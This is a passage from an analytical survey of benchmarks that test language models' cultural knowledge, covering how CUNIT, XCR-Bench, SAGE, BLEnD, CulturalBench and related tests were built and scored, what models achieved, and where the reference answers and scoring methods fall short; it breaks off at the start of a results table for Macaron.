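To compare two objects, Li and colleagues used a standard measure called Jaccard similarity:

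Sim(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two objects' sets of features. The top of the fraction is the number of features in both sets, and the bottom is the number of features found in at least one set. Scores range from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

The sample prompts in Li and colleagues' paper include these features for the wedding example:

- bridal veil: female, bride, wedding, good luck, modesty
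- honggaitou: female, bride, wedding, good luck, happiness
- cheongsam: female, wedding, Chinese nationalism

The veil and the honggaitou share four of their six distinct features, so their similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67. The veil and the cheongsam share two of six, or about 0.33, so the honggaitou is the reference answer.

Each question is a triplet of a query object and two candidates from another country. Li and colleagues used a triplet only if one candidate's similarity to the query was above 0.5 and the other's was below 0.5. Without this rule, many questions would have offered two objects almost unrelated to the query, and an incidental shared feature would have decided the answer. The final set has 1,425 triplets, 700 for clothing and 725 for food.

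They also sorted the triplets into three difficulty bands by the gap between the two similarities, which is about 0.33 in the wedding example. The easiest band contains triplets with a gap more than half a standard deviation above the average, the hardest contains those more than half a standard deviation below it, and the middle contains the rest. The standard deviation measures how widely the gaps vary. From easiest to hardest, the bands have 231, 221 and 248 triplets for clothing and 156, 230 and 339 for food, so nearly half of the food triplets are in the hardest band.

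Because the feature sets are so small, a single feature can change the similarities a lot. For example, brides wear the cheongsam, and if the annotators had added "bride" to its features, its similarity to the veil would have risen from 0.33 to 0.5 and the triplet would no longer have met the rule. Other versions of the sample prompts add "festival" instead, which lowers the similarity to about 0.29. In the hardest band, where the candidates have closer similarities, one more phrase in a Wikipedia article could reverse the reference answer.

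### How people and models scored

Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are now long out of date. In one setting, the prompts included the objects' names and features, and in the other, only the names. Two people answered the same questions for comparison. The table gives their accuracy and that of GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt and no solved example.

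| Triplets | People, with features | GPT-3.5, with features | People, names only | GPT-3.5, names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, easiest | 100% | 50% | 94% | 48% |
| Clothing, middle | 96% | 55% | 89% | 51% |
| Clothing, hardest | 79% | 46% | 67% | 48% |
| Food, easiest | 95% | 66% | 92% | 59% |
| Food, middle | 82% | 52% | 64% | 69% |
| Food, hardest | 77% | 44% | 68% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 performed at about chance on clothing. On food, it averaged 60% across all triplets when given only the names and 51% when also given the features. Li and colleagues say that features improved GPT-3.5's accuracy, but with the plain prompt, they raised it by only about one percentage point on clothing and lowered it on food.

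The Llama models averaged between 35% and 49% with the same prompt. A model could score well below 50% on this two-option test even if it knew the right answers, because Li and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless it placed the two candidates on either side of a "greater than" or "less than" sign. In one example, the model had to say whether soubane cloth or the isiagu, an Igbo men's shirt, is closer to the honggaitou. It put the two in the correct order but inserted the honggaitou between them, so it got no credit. The smaller Llama model often had trouble with the format, so its scores partly measure how well it followed instructions.

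GPT-3.5 scored 69% on the middle band of food questions with names only, against 64% for the human baseline. That gap of about ten questions out of 230 probably reflects the choice of judges more than the strength of the model. Both judges came from China, and it seems that one answered the questions with features and the other those without, so each human score may come from a single person. The researchers had also given the judges a tutorial on the objects. The judges did better on objects from Eastern countries and might have struggled with Italian or Nigerian food.

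This makes the human scores a poor guide to what people in the ten countries know, though they do show that a well-briefed reader can reproduce most of the reference answers. Someone who knew a dish from home might score lower, because they would sometimes disagree with Wikipedia.

### Answering without knowing the objects

When the prompt lists the features, the task requires no knowledge of clothes or food. A person who had never heard of a honggaitou could get every question right by counting the shared features and dividing. The human judge scored 79% on the hardest clothing triplets, so evidently didn't do this. Because the task doesn't require knowledge of clothing, GPT-3.5's 50% with features is weak evidence that it lacked that knowledge. *CROPE*, a test for vision-language models, similarly separates what a model has learned in training from what it can take from the prompt.

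Li and colleagues checked this by replacing the names with "concept A", "concept B" and "concept C", so that the models were given only the features. GPT-3.5's score on the easiest clothing triplets stayed at 50%, but its score on the easiest food triplets rose from 66% to 79%. The food names had apparently made its comparisons worse, perhaps because it associated them with ingredients or countries, which don't count in this test.

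The instructions may have caused some of the errors. They told the models to rank the candidates by "similarity feature overlap" but not to divide by the total number of features, which can change the answer. In an invented example, a dish has three features. One candidate has two of these and no others, so its similarity is 2/3. Another has all three plus four more, so its similarity is 3/7. The reference answer is the first candidate, but anyone who only counts shared features will choose the second. Li and colleagues don't report how many triplets have this problem. It is more likely to arise in the hardest band, where the similarities are close together.

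They also tried one-shot prompting, which adds a solved example, and chain-of-thought prompting, which adds an example with its reasoning written out. With features and chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5 averaged 57% on clothing, its best result there, but 48% on food. When the researchers also removed the names, it got only 25% on the hardest food triplets. That is too far below 50% to be guesswork, so the model must have been following some rule that often led to the wrong candidate.

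A faulty example may also explain odd results with the longer prompts. The solved example in the paper's appendix compares the jeongjagwan, a hat that upper-class Korean men wore in the Joseon period, with the Roman calceus and pileus. However, the features listed for these items are almost exactly those of the honggaitou, the cheongsam and the bridal veil, so the jeongjagwan is described as something brides wear for luck. The pileus matches those features more closely, but the example gives the calceus as the answer. If the prompts included this version, the example taught the models to ignore the features. The error may only be a copying mistake in the appendix. The plain prompt contains no example, so its results are safer to rely on.

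### Order, rarity and distance

Li and colleagues asked each question twice, with the candidates in opposite orders, to test whether the models' answers were consistent. GPT-3.5 was noticeably more consistent than either Llama model. This suggests that it was responding to the content of the questions, but its consistent answers could still be wrong. Li and colleagues class a wrong answer given in both orders as an error of cultural knowledge. That label is too confident when the features are in the prompt, because the model may just have compared them badly.

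The larger Llama model scored exactly 50.00% in most of the runs without names. A model gets this score if it always picks the candidate in the same position and every question comes in both orders. The larger Llama's answers probably didn't depend on the objects at all, although the accuracy alone could also suggest that it compared them and couldn't tell them apart.

To study rare objects, Li and colleagues searched Google for each object's name with its country and used the number of results as a rough measure of how much people write about it. Most objects had few results, though a few had very many. The researchers then assigned each triplet the highest count among its objects and compared GPT-3.5's accuracy on the top and bottom thirds. The model did better on the top third for both clothing and food, whichever prompt style they used.

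The measure is crude, since a triplet with the honggaitou counts as well known if it also contains the bridal veil. The prompt in these runs included the features, so a model that relied on them alone should have done equally well on rare and familiar objects. The difference suggests that GPT-3.5 also relied on what it associated with the names. It could also arise because well-known objects have longer Wikipedia articles and therefore better features. Repeating the comparison without names would help separate these explanations.

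Distance between cultures had less effect. Li and colleagues found that garments from different Asian countries tend to share more features with one another, and expected this similarity to affect the models' performance. When the prompt included features, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better on triplets that mixed Eastern and Western cultures than on triplets from only one side, although its scores on the mixed triplets also varied more. When the prompt gave only names, there was no clear difference.

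### Objects with no close match

The 0.5 rule means that every question in CUNIT has a fairly close match as its answer. Objects with no such match in another country, including some of the most culture-specific ones, can appear only as distractors. A model also cannot answer that neither candidate is a good match. Kabir and colleagues, by contrast, let annotators mark an item as non-transferable, and *Language Unalignability* (2026) argues that some concepts resist this kind of alignment.

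In *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sort the concept pairs in SAGE, a benchmark in Chinese and Spanish, into full matches, partial matches and cases where one culture has no equivalent. The Chinese word *guojia*, for example, partly matches both *nación* (nation) and *estado* (state) in Spanish. *Yuan*, roughly a fated bond between people, has no true Spanish counterpart, and Guo and colleagues warn against treating it as *destino* (destiny). SAGE places these concepts in everyday situations, such as a food festival or an art exhibition. Its questions are mostly multiple-choice, with some true/false and short-answer ones.

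Without extra background information, OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best average on SAGE, scoring 0.41 out of 1 on the Chinese questions. A small Llama model averaged 0.04. True/false questions make up a fifth of the test, so guessing on those alone would score about 0.10. Guo and colleagues count a missing answer as wrong, and the Llama model must have lost many of its points by not answering or by answering in the wrong form. SAGE also covers many abstract ideas about values and religion, so even GPT-4o's score is weak evidence of how well it would match dishes and garments.

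There appear to be no published CUNIT scores for models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A current model could probably count shared features easily, so a high score on the version with features would mean very little. The names-only version would be more worth repeating, ideally with judges from all ten countries and "neither" as a possible answer.

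## Adapting a concept to another culture and judging which cultures are alike

CUNIT has a model choose which of two objects is the closer match. People more often need a model to find the match itself, as when a translator wants to know what a Bengali family might decorate the house for instead of Halloween. XCR-Bench, which Kabir and colleagues released in January 2026, includes such a task, along with two that concern only Western culture.

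### Finding and filling in British and American items

Kabir and colleagues took most of their items from CANDLE and from Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to national customs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote an everyday sentence around every item, and two annotators chose the best. In one of them, a woman never takes off her wedding ring because it stands for her marriage. The benchmark sets three tasks on such sentences:

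- Identification: the model reads the sentence and a definition of a culture-specific item, and has to pick out "wedding ring".
- Prediction: the researchers blank out "wedding ring", and the model has to fill the gap.
- Adaptation: the model has to replace the marked item with something that suits Chinese, Arab or Bengali readers, once in English and once in the readers' own language.

Kabir and colleagues put the size of their benchmark at about 4,900 parallel sentences in the paper's abstract, but at 4,136 in the body. They appear to have posted only one version, so there is no correction to show which figure is right. The lower figure fits their breakdown by type, which adds up to 1,034 items, each adapted for four target cultures. Of those items, 172 are rituals, 38 are food and drink, and only 12 concern clothing. Much of the rest is etiquette.

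The table shows the results for the first two tasks, in percent. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | Identification, exact | Identification, lenient | Prediction, exact | Prediction, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59 | 60 | 47 | 82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48 | 60 | 47 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 55 | 60 | 44 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 58 | 44 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49 | 57 | 43 | 79 |
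| Llama 3.3 | 53 | 49 | 35 | 70 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 45 | 58 | 32 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 51 | 55 | 30 | 69 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models are much better at prediction than at identification, but their results don't really show which task is harder. Models did better at prediction only on the lenient scores, which measure different things in the two tasks. The lenient score compares spelling for identification but meaning for prediction, where it gives partial credit to any phrase that a second program rates as related. On the exact scores, all eight models did better at identification, but the exact identification score doesn't penalise extra answers, so a model could list half the sentence without losing points.

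Some of the reference answers are also debatable. In a sentence about decorating the house for a holiday, "Christmas" fills the gap as well as "Halloween" but earns no exact credit. In another sentence, a man thanks a stranger for holding the elevator door, and the item to find is "thanked", though thanking people may not be especially British or American. This sentence belongs to the etiquette category, where every model got its lowest lenient identification score.

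### Finding a counterpart

Only the adaptation task requires knowledge of non-Western culture. Two native annotators for each target culture produced the reference answers separately, and an expert settled their disagreements. The annotators could choose from four kinds of equivalence, which the guidelines illustrate with Arab examples.

| Kind | Original | Arab version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct equivalent | Pub gathering | Qahwa (coffee) gathering |
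| Similar function | Trick-or-treating | Children receiving Eid gifts |
| Neutral expression | Friendly banter | Light-hearted teasing |
| Non-transferable | Meeting through a dating app | None |

Coffee is a loose match for the pub, but it can work as a direct equivalent in the right sentence, because the sentence determines which features of an item matter. For the sentence about a family decorating their house for Halloween, the annotators chose the Lantern Festival for Chinese readers, Eid or Ramadan for Arab readers, Durga Puja for West Bengal and Eid-ul-Fitr for Bangladesh. People decorate for all of these occasions, although none is a night of ghosts and costumes.

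Kabir and colleagues score each adaptation with BERTScore, an automatic measure of its similarity to the reference. BERTScore uses a language model to match each word in the adaptation with the word closest in meaning in the reference, does the same in reverse, and combines the two results. They score both the replaced item and the whole sentence, but the whole-sentence score is less informative because most of the sentence stays the same.

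This scoring can mark down a good answer. Chinese families also put up lanterns for the Mid-Autumn Festival, but a model that gave that answer would lose points because the reference is "Lantern Festival". Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that several adaptations can be valid. In Bengali, for instance, a relaxing "long drive" could become rickshaw rides and street food, or remain a long drive. They treat this as healthy variety among annotators, but the scoring still compares each answer with a single reference.

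The next table gives the average similarity of the replaced item to the reference across the eight models, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

| Target culture | Adapted in English | Adapted in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 35 | 72 |
| Arab | 30 | 66 |
| Bengali (West Bengal) | 31 | 45 |
| Bengali (Bangladesh) | 29 | 43 |

A score of 35 doesn't mean that 35% of the answers were acceptable, and nobody has established what score an acceptable answer would get. Kabir and colleagues infer that models adapt better when they write in the target language, but they used a different scoring model for each language, and one scorer may give higher scores than another to equally good answers. The English scorer may also do poorly on transliterated words such as *bisht*, an Arab cloak. The same problem affects the ranking of Chinese culture above Arab and Bengali culture.

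### West Bengal and Bangladesh

The comparison between the two Bengali regions is fairer because it uses the same scorers for both. West Bengal is an Indian state with about 38% of the world's Bengali speakers, and Bangladesh is a mostly Muslim country with about 59%. On average, the models' answers were closer to the West Bengal references by about two points in English and one and a half in Bengali.

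These differences are small. Kabir and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for West Bengal in five of the sixteen comparisons of replaced items. They stress that every significant result favoured West Bengal, but their test was one-sided, so it could not have found a significant advantage for Bangladesh. The models' word choices are more convincing evidence. The models often replaced Christmas or Halloween with Puja, a Hindu festival, instead of Eid, and used *dada* for "brother", which is more typical of West Bengal, instead of *bhai*.

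The prompt seems to have asked for a Bengali adaptation without naming a region. If so, the result shows which Bengali region the models default to, and they might be equally accurate about Bangladeshi customs. Rerunning the test with the region named would help to check this. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a similar effect in three open models that answered questions about social norms. When a question named no country, the models behaved as if it were about the United States, and naming a country helped most when that country was far from this default.

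XCR-Bench's Western starting points also limit which concepts it can test. The honggaitou could be the answer to a question about a bridal veil, but a custom with no Western starting point, such as the kola-nut rite, is unlikely to appear.

### Concepts with no counterpart

SAGE, by contrast, includes concepts that only one of its two cultures has, a case Guo and colleagues call "cultural vacancy". Experts chose 210 core concepts, each backed by at least one academic source. The questions are set in 15 kinds of situation, such as a wedding or a discussion after a film.

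The question doesn't name the concept, so the model has to infer it from the situation. Many of the wrong options are plausible mistakes that people make about an unfamiliar culture. One is assuming that a symbol means the same thing everywhere. Another is equating a foreign idea with a familiar one, such as *yuan* with *destino*. This is a sensible way to test for vacancy, since the model has to reject a tempting equivalent. But the main results group scores by topic rather than by type of match, so they don't show whether models do worse on concepts without a counterpart.

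The size of SAGE is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues count 4,530 questions by adding an initial set of 1,365 to an expanded set of 3,165. In each language, the expanded set has exactly 100 more questions than the initial set on each of nine topics. This suggests that the expanded set already includes the initial questions, in which case SAGE has 3,165 different questions.

The topic most relevant to food and clothing is "life and practices", which also covers housing and transport. GPT-4o scored 0.39 out of 1 on it in Chinese and 0.37 in Spanish, close to its overall average in each language.

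Guo and colleagues then added either a one-sentence definition of the concept or a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ. With the detailed explanation, GPT-4o's score on metaphors and symbols rose from 0.45 to 0.93 in Chinese and from 0.38 to 0.86 in Spanish. Qwen 2.5, a smaller Chinese model, gained more than 0.60 on average in both languages, while the two Llama models gained between 0.20 and 0.27. Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the knowledge but fail to apply it. That may be true, but a detailed explanation can also give away the answer, so a model with no prior knowledge of *yuan* could score well by using the information in the prompt.

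### Can every concept be mapped?

Shu-Kai Hsieh and Da-Chen Lian of National Taiwan University argue in *Language Unalignability* (October 2026) that some concepts cannot be translated without losing meaning, so a benchmark that marks answers against one translation will sometimes penalise a model for failing an impossible task.

They represent a concept by its uses. A language model reads many sentences containing a word and turns each use into a point, with similar uses close together. The points form a cloud. Hsieh and Lian set two conditions for a faithful mapping between a word's cloud and that of its translation:

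- The centre of one cloud has to land near the centre of the other, so that the typical meaning is right.
- Uses that were near neighbours in the original cloud have to remain near neighbours, so that the distinctions between uses survive.

Their main example is the Mandarin phrase *xīn kǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work. The English "good job" roughly matches its typical meaning, but merges several uses of the Mandarin phrase that depend on the speakers' relative status and on who owes whom a favour. A concept counts as unalignable if no mapping meets both conditions within a chosen margin of error. Hsieh and Lian accept that the impossibility is therefore relative to that margin and to the model that produced the points.

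They describe three ways this can happen. One language may mark a distinction that the other lacks, such as levels of politeness. A word may change over time, as *qíng* did when its main meaning moved from "circumstances" to "feeling". Or the two words may belong to different kinds of category.

The evidence is indirect. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences for each of 204 languages. A language's family predicted translation quality about as well as the amount of available data did, but its script was not a significant predictor. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles about some language families much better than others, averaging 0.70 out of 1 on languages with no known relatives and 0.29 on Papuan languages. Differences in training data could explain much of this.

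Hsieh and Lian studied how nine models handle Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan. The models' internal activity grouped Yami with related languages and with others that have little text online. Hsieh and Lian then restricted part of the training to the internal units that seemed most specific to a language, but this improved translation no more than using randomly chosen units. The experiment tested one method of improving translation, not whether any particular Yami concept can be mapped into Chinese.

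None of this evidence covers garments or dishes. The examples are honorifics, conversational phrases and words whose meaning has changed. One sample question involves an Indigenous festival, but it is about why somebody keeps pausing in a conversation. The name of a dish usually refers to one recognisable thing, so a gloss may lose fewer distinctions. The argument could plausibly extend to the kola nut, which is mainly an ingredient for many English speakers and central to a rite for the Igbo, but that would need testing. Hsieh and Lian's proposal to accept "no faithful gloss" as an answer would be useful for objects in any case.

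### Which countries resemble one another

A model that has learned individual customs may still be wrong about how widely they vary. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) illustrates this with driving. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left, so a model should be uncertain about the side when a question names no country and confident when it does. In a small demonstration with 25 questions and five countries, Llama 3.1 8B often failed to do this. Naming Iran made it more certain on only 24% of the questions, and naming India or the United States on 48%. Yet the model answered fewer questions correctly about the United States than about any of the other four countries, so accuracy about customs seems partly separate from recognizing how much they vary.

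*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, extends the idea to 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. For each domain, the researchers asked eight models the same question about every country and recorded the probability of each possible answer. They then calculated how similar the answers were for each pair of countries. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, explains the method.

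It draws on Cultural Consensus Theory, an approach from anthropology for questions without an answer key. According to *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), the theory estimates a group's shared answers from how much its members agree, and gives more weight to those who agree with the rest.

Two numbers summarise the similarities in each domain. Effective rank estimates how many distinct patterns there are, and the spectral gap ratio measures how far one shared pattern dominates. Both come from spectral analysis, which splits the grid of similarities into patterns and gives each a weight, called an eigenvalue. In an invented example with four countries, the four weights add up to 4 because each country has a similarity of 1 with itself. Effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy of the weights' shares of the total, a standard way of counting how many weights matter. The gap ratio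 is the largest weight divided by the next largest.

| Domain | Similarity between countries | Weights | Effective rank | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.9 for every pair | 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.4 | 37 |
| Food | 0.5 for every pair | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Religion | 1 within each of two pairs, 0 across them | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Currency | 0 for every pair | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |

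House numbers look much the same everywhere, so one pattern dominates. Each country in the example has its own currency, so there are four patterns and none dominates. Religion divides the countries into two blocs. Food lies in between. Its combination of wide local variety and shared staples gives it a fairly high rank and a clear gap.

The main finding, according to MBZUAI, is that all eight models treated food like currency, as if each country's national dish had nothing in common with its neighbours' dishes. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn national dishes as separate labels and miss the ingredients and cooking styles that countries share. The article also says that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, always treated countries as alike, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about all eight models.

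The human data provide only limited support for calling this a mistake. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and they too put national dish near currency at the country-specific end. A single ranking can't show whether they also thought some countries had similar cuisines. The question itself may partly explain the result, because a national dish is often one that sets a country apart. A model could name a different dish for every country and still correctly describe several of them as rice with beans.

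Larger models weren't consistently better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter version, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma scored about the same. All eight models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the tests were only in English, so the results may not hold for the large commercial systems of late 2026.

The researchers also tested whether the structural measure predicts how well models recommend recipes. GPT-4o played users with breakfast habits taken from ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had done well on the structural measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes, while Gemma did worse despite its strength on factual tests. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship. Seven of the volunteers rated a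 sample of the conversations and broadly agreed with the automated judge's ranking, but they found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

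## Text questions about single objects and customs

CUNIT and XCR-Bench test how concepts correspond across cultures, but most text benchmarks use questions about one dish, garment or custom in one place, such as what mapo tofu contains or how people in Singapore reserve a seat. The meaning of a correct answer depends on who wrote the question and where the reference answer came from, even when the questions look alike.

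### Completing a fact about food

One of the simplest designs gives the model a sentence with a gap. *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (Zhou, Karidi and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for FMLAMA, a collection of dishes and their ingredients from Wikidata, with typical items such as "Mapo tofu is a dish made with ___". The full collection has 33,600 entries in 250 languages, but the main English test has 1,549 dishes from 14 countries. About 60% of these dishes come from the United States and western or southern Europe, and none come from Africa. The researchers also left out dishes with more than one country of origin, so foods shared by neighbouring countries are missing.

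A program ranks every ingredient in the test by the probability that the model gives it in the gap. The score, average precision, is higher when the right ingredients are near the top. Suppose a dish contains tofu and pork, and the model ranks tofu first, salt second and pork third. The proportion of right ingredients is 1 out of 1 at tofu's position and 2 out of 3 at pork's. The score is the average of these two proportions, or about 83%.

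Zhou and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that lists the same ten common ingredients for every dish. The baseline scored 13%. BERT and T5, two families of language model from before ChatGPT, did no better, scoring between 6% and 13%. Llama 3 scored highest at 31%, followed by Qwen2 at 29% and Llama 2 at 22%.

These scores are low partly because the reference answers are incomplete. The average dish has only two listed ingredients. The entry for soy sauce chicken, for instance, lists chicken but not soy sauce, so a model gets no credit for answering soy sauce. Three people familiar with each cuisine therefore regraded Llama 3's top answers, accepting reasonable substitutes and traditional ingredients missing from Wikidata. They accepted from 45% of the answers for Russia to 72% for Britain.

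Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models favour American food. That fits the results for the older models, but the evidence for Llama 3 is mixed. Its average precision was 37% for American dishes, 38% for Indian dishes and 46% for Iranian dishes, though there were only 21 Iranian dishes. Human graders accepted 70% of its answers on American dishes, 69% on Chinese dishes and 56% on Italian dishes. Different people graded each cuisine, so small differences mean little, but the results do not show a simple divide between Western and non-Western food.

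A model can also get an ingredient right without knowing the dish. Pasta made up 47% of Llama 3's wrong answers for Italian dishes, and butter 45% of those for French dishes. The model had apparently recognised the country and guessed a typical ingredient. The same guess counts as correct when the dish does contain pasta or butter.

### Everyday questions put to people in many countries

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected answers from people for *BLEnD* because encyclopedias rarely record ordinary habits. They asked the same 500 questions of people from 16 countries and regions, including Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria, Assam, West Java and North Korea. One question was "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" The questions cover food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure, with no category for clothing.

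At least two people from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions per category. The researchers then removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country, including those that contained a proper noun from a single country. This makes the countries easier to compare, but it excludes direct questions about most culture-specific concepts. For example, BLEnD can't include the question "What is a honggaitou?", and the word could appear only as an answer to a general question, such as what brides wear.

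Five people from each place answered every question, each giving up to three short answers. They could also reply that the question didn't apply to their culture, that it had no specific answer or that they didn't know. When someone didn't know, the researchers asked another person, until they had five valid responses or more than five people had said they didn't know. Other local people then removed nonsensical answers and merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep".

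The benchmark has 15,000 short-answer questions and 37,557 multiple-choice ones. A short answer counts as correct if it matches any annotator's answer. In the multiple-choice questions, the correct option is the annotators' most common answer, and the wrong options are answers from other countries. A model can therefore sometimes rule out a wrong option because it sounds foreign.

The researchers tested 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the average scores on short-answer questions in the local language.

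| Country or region | Average score |
|---|---|
| United States | 79% |
| Spain | 69% |
| Iran | 51% |
| North Korea | 42% |
| Northern Nigeria | 21% |
| Ethiopia | 12% |

GPT-4 did best overall, but even its scores differed by as much as 57 percentage points between places. Some of this difference reflects language skills, since a model that writes poor Amharic will do badly on questions about Ethiopia even if it knows the answers. GPT-4's mistakes suggest that it also lacks some cultural knowledge. It often answered food questions about West Java with seblak, one of the region's best-known dishes, regardless of the question. For North Korea, many of its wrong answers described life in South Korea.

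#### Questions that don't fit the place

When everyone gets the same questions, some make no sense locally. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Bulgarian who was asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival, an East Asian holiday. Asking what people in Northern Nigeria eat at Thanksgiving would be the same mistake. A model that rejected the question would show more understanding than one that named a plausible Nigerian dish.

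In the multiple-choice version, Myung and colleagues removed a question for all countries if it had a "not applicable" response from any country. This tends to remove some of the most culture-specific questions, such as those about festivals that only some countries celebrate. For short answers, they ignored questions that three or more annotators couldn't answer.

The "don't know" responses suggest that the questions suited some places better than others. Northern Nigeria had the most, at 1.9 per question, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. They were most common for questions about sport and holidays, and Myung and colleagues attribute this to people in some places not following or celebrating certain events. The models' poor results on Northern Nigeria may be partly due to the questions, although this is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points with the United States.

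#### The 2026 extension

Ousidhoum and colleagues extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs for a public competition. The additions include Morocco, Egypt, Japan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and the Basque Country. With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer sets. It scored 31% on Morocco in Arabic and 85% on Singapore in English. The competition's top-ranked team also averaged 59.5%.

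The organisers based their main results on the new sets because developers may have trained models on the original ones, which have been public since 2024. This only partly solves the problem, because the new sets mostly reuse the original questions in translation or with another country's name, so mainly the answers are new.

### Questions written to catch models out

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *CulturalBench* from questions that people wrote to make a model fail. Each writer started with a custom from their own life, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned the custom into a four-option question ("What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?"), which the writer could edit. The writer then tried the question on another model and revised it to make it harder, for example by adding a negative.

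This produced more than 3,600 questions, and the researchers reviewed them and kept just over 3,000. Five people from the relevant country or region then answered each question. They could select several options, say that none was right or say that they didn't know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five people agreed on an option. This removed over two-fifths of the remaining questions and left 1,696 from 45 countries and regions. The average is 38 questions per region, so one answer can move a region's score by nearly three percentage points.

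CulturalBench has an Easy version, which is ordinary multiple choice, and a Hard version, in which the model is given each option separately and labels it true or false. The model gets credit for a Hard question only if all four labels are right. Chance level is 25% on Easy and about 6% on Hard. OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, scored 89.6% on Easy and 61.4% on Hard, while the human baseline was 92.4% on both.

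Chiu and colleagues suspect that models rely partly on guessing in the Easy version. They tested this with a program that ignored the question and picked the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name. It got 40% right, so some items can evidently be guessed from the country alone, as when chopsticks are an option in a question about China.

The drop from 90% on the Easy version to 61% on the Hard version is weaker evidence of guessing, because a model could score 61% on Hard while judging single statements almost as accurately as it answers Easy questions. If it judged each statement correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four right 61% of the time.

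The models did worse on the 142 questions with more than one right answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, where both chopsticks and spoons can be correct. They averaged 50% on questions with one right answer and 21% on those with several. For people, the gap was only six points. The models tended to choose the most typical answer and reject others that were also true.

### What a majority vote does to local customs

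SCALE avoided a majority vote because such a vote can delete genuine regional items, and CulturalBench's four-out-of-five rule carries the same risk. The next table shows how often an answer would pass under that rule and under BLEnD's short-answer scoring, which needs only one person in five to give the answer. The calculation treats annotators as a random sample of the country who answer independently.

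| Share of the country that would give the answer | At least one of five | At least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99% | 92% |
| 70% | Over 99% | 53% |
| 50% | 97% | 19% |
| 30% | 83% | 3% |
| 10% | 41% | Under 0.1% |

A question about Nigeria whose answer is the kola-nut rite would probably miss CulturalBench's threshold unless most of the annotators were Igbo or knew Igbo customs. The local artifacts that DOSA's players added after their game would face the same problem in a test about India as a whole. The most popular answer to a BLEnD question got an average of 3.2 votes out of five, so it would typically miss the threshold too.

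The rule can leave a custom out, and it can also mark an option as false when most of the annotators accepted it. Suppose four people choose one option and three of them also choose another. The question is kept, but the second option has fewer than four votes, so the Hard version treats it as false. A model that accepts it gets the whole question wrong.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) criticises both BLEnD and CulturalBench for using a few annotators to represent a culture. It also objects to benchmarks that treat majority votes as the truth, because people within a culture normally disagree. It doesn't list CulturalBench among these, but the objection seems to apply, since CulturalBench requires more agreement than a simple majority.

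Two remedies are fairly easy. One is to name a smaller group in the question and recruit annotators from it, as Chiu and colleagues did for a few groups, including African Americans and people in Wales. The other, which AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend, is to keep the disagreement in the data. BLEnD already records the number of votes for each answer, so researchers could give partial credit for less common ones.

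### Reasoning with cultural facts

*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work something out from a custom, rather than only whether they know it. The benchmark uses 100 templates, which are questions with blanks. One lists four gifts and asks how many would be suitable for the wedding of a friend of a given nationality. Another asks how many days after a death people perform a given ritual.

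Two people from each of 20 countries filled in the templates with local content and could skip any that made no sense there. They wrote the question and four options in English, then translated them into a local language such as Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu or Egyptian Arabic. The distractors had to come from the same culture, so a model couldn't rule out options for being foreign, as it sometimes can in BLEnD. Three other native speakers answered every translated question, and all three agreed on 91%.

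The researchers also made a true and a false statement from each question. The question and its two statements appear in both languages, which gives six items for each of 1,977 situations, or 11,862 in all. A model that answers correctly in English but not in Yoruba probably has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it in Yoruba. A test in only one language can't distinguish this failure from a lack of knowledge.

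Elsetohy and colleagues presented the results at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. The overall score below is the average across both kinds of question and both languages. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before answering.

| Model | Overall | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, local language |
|---|---|---|---|
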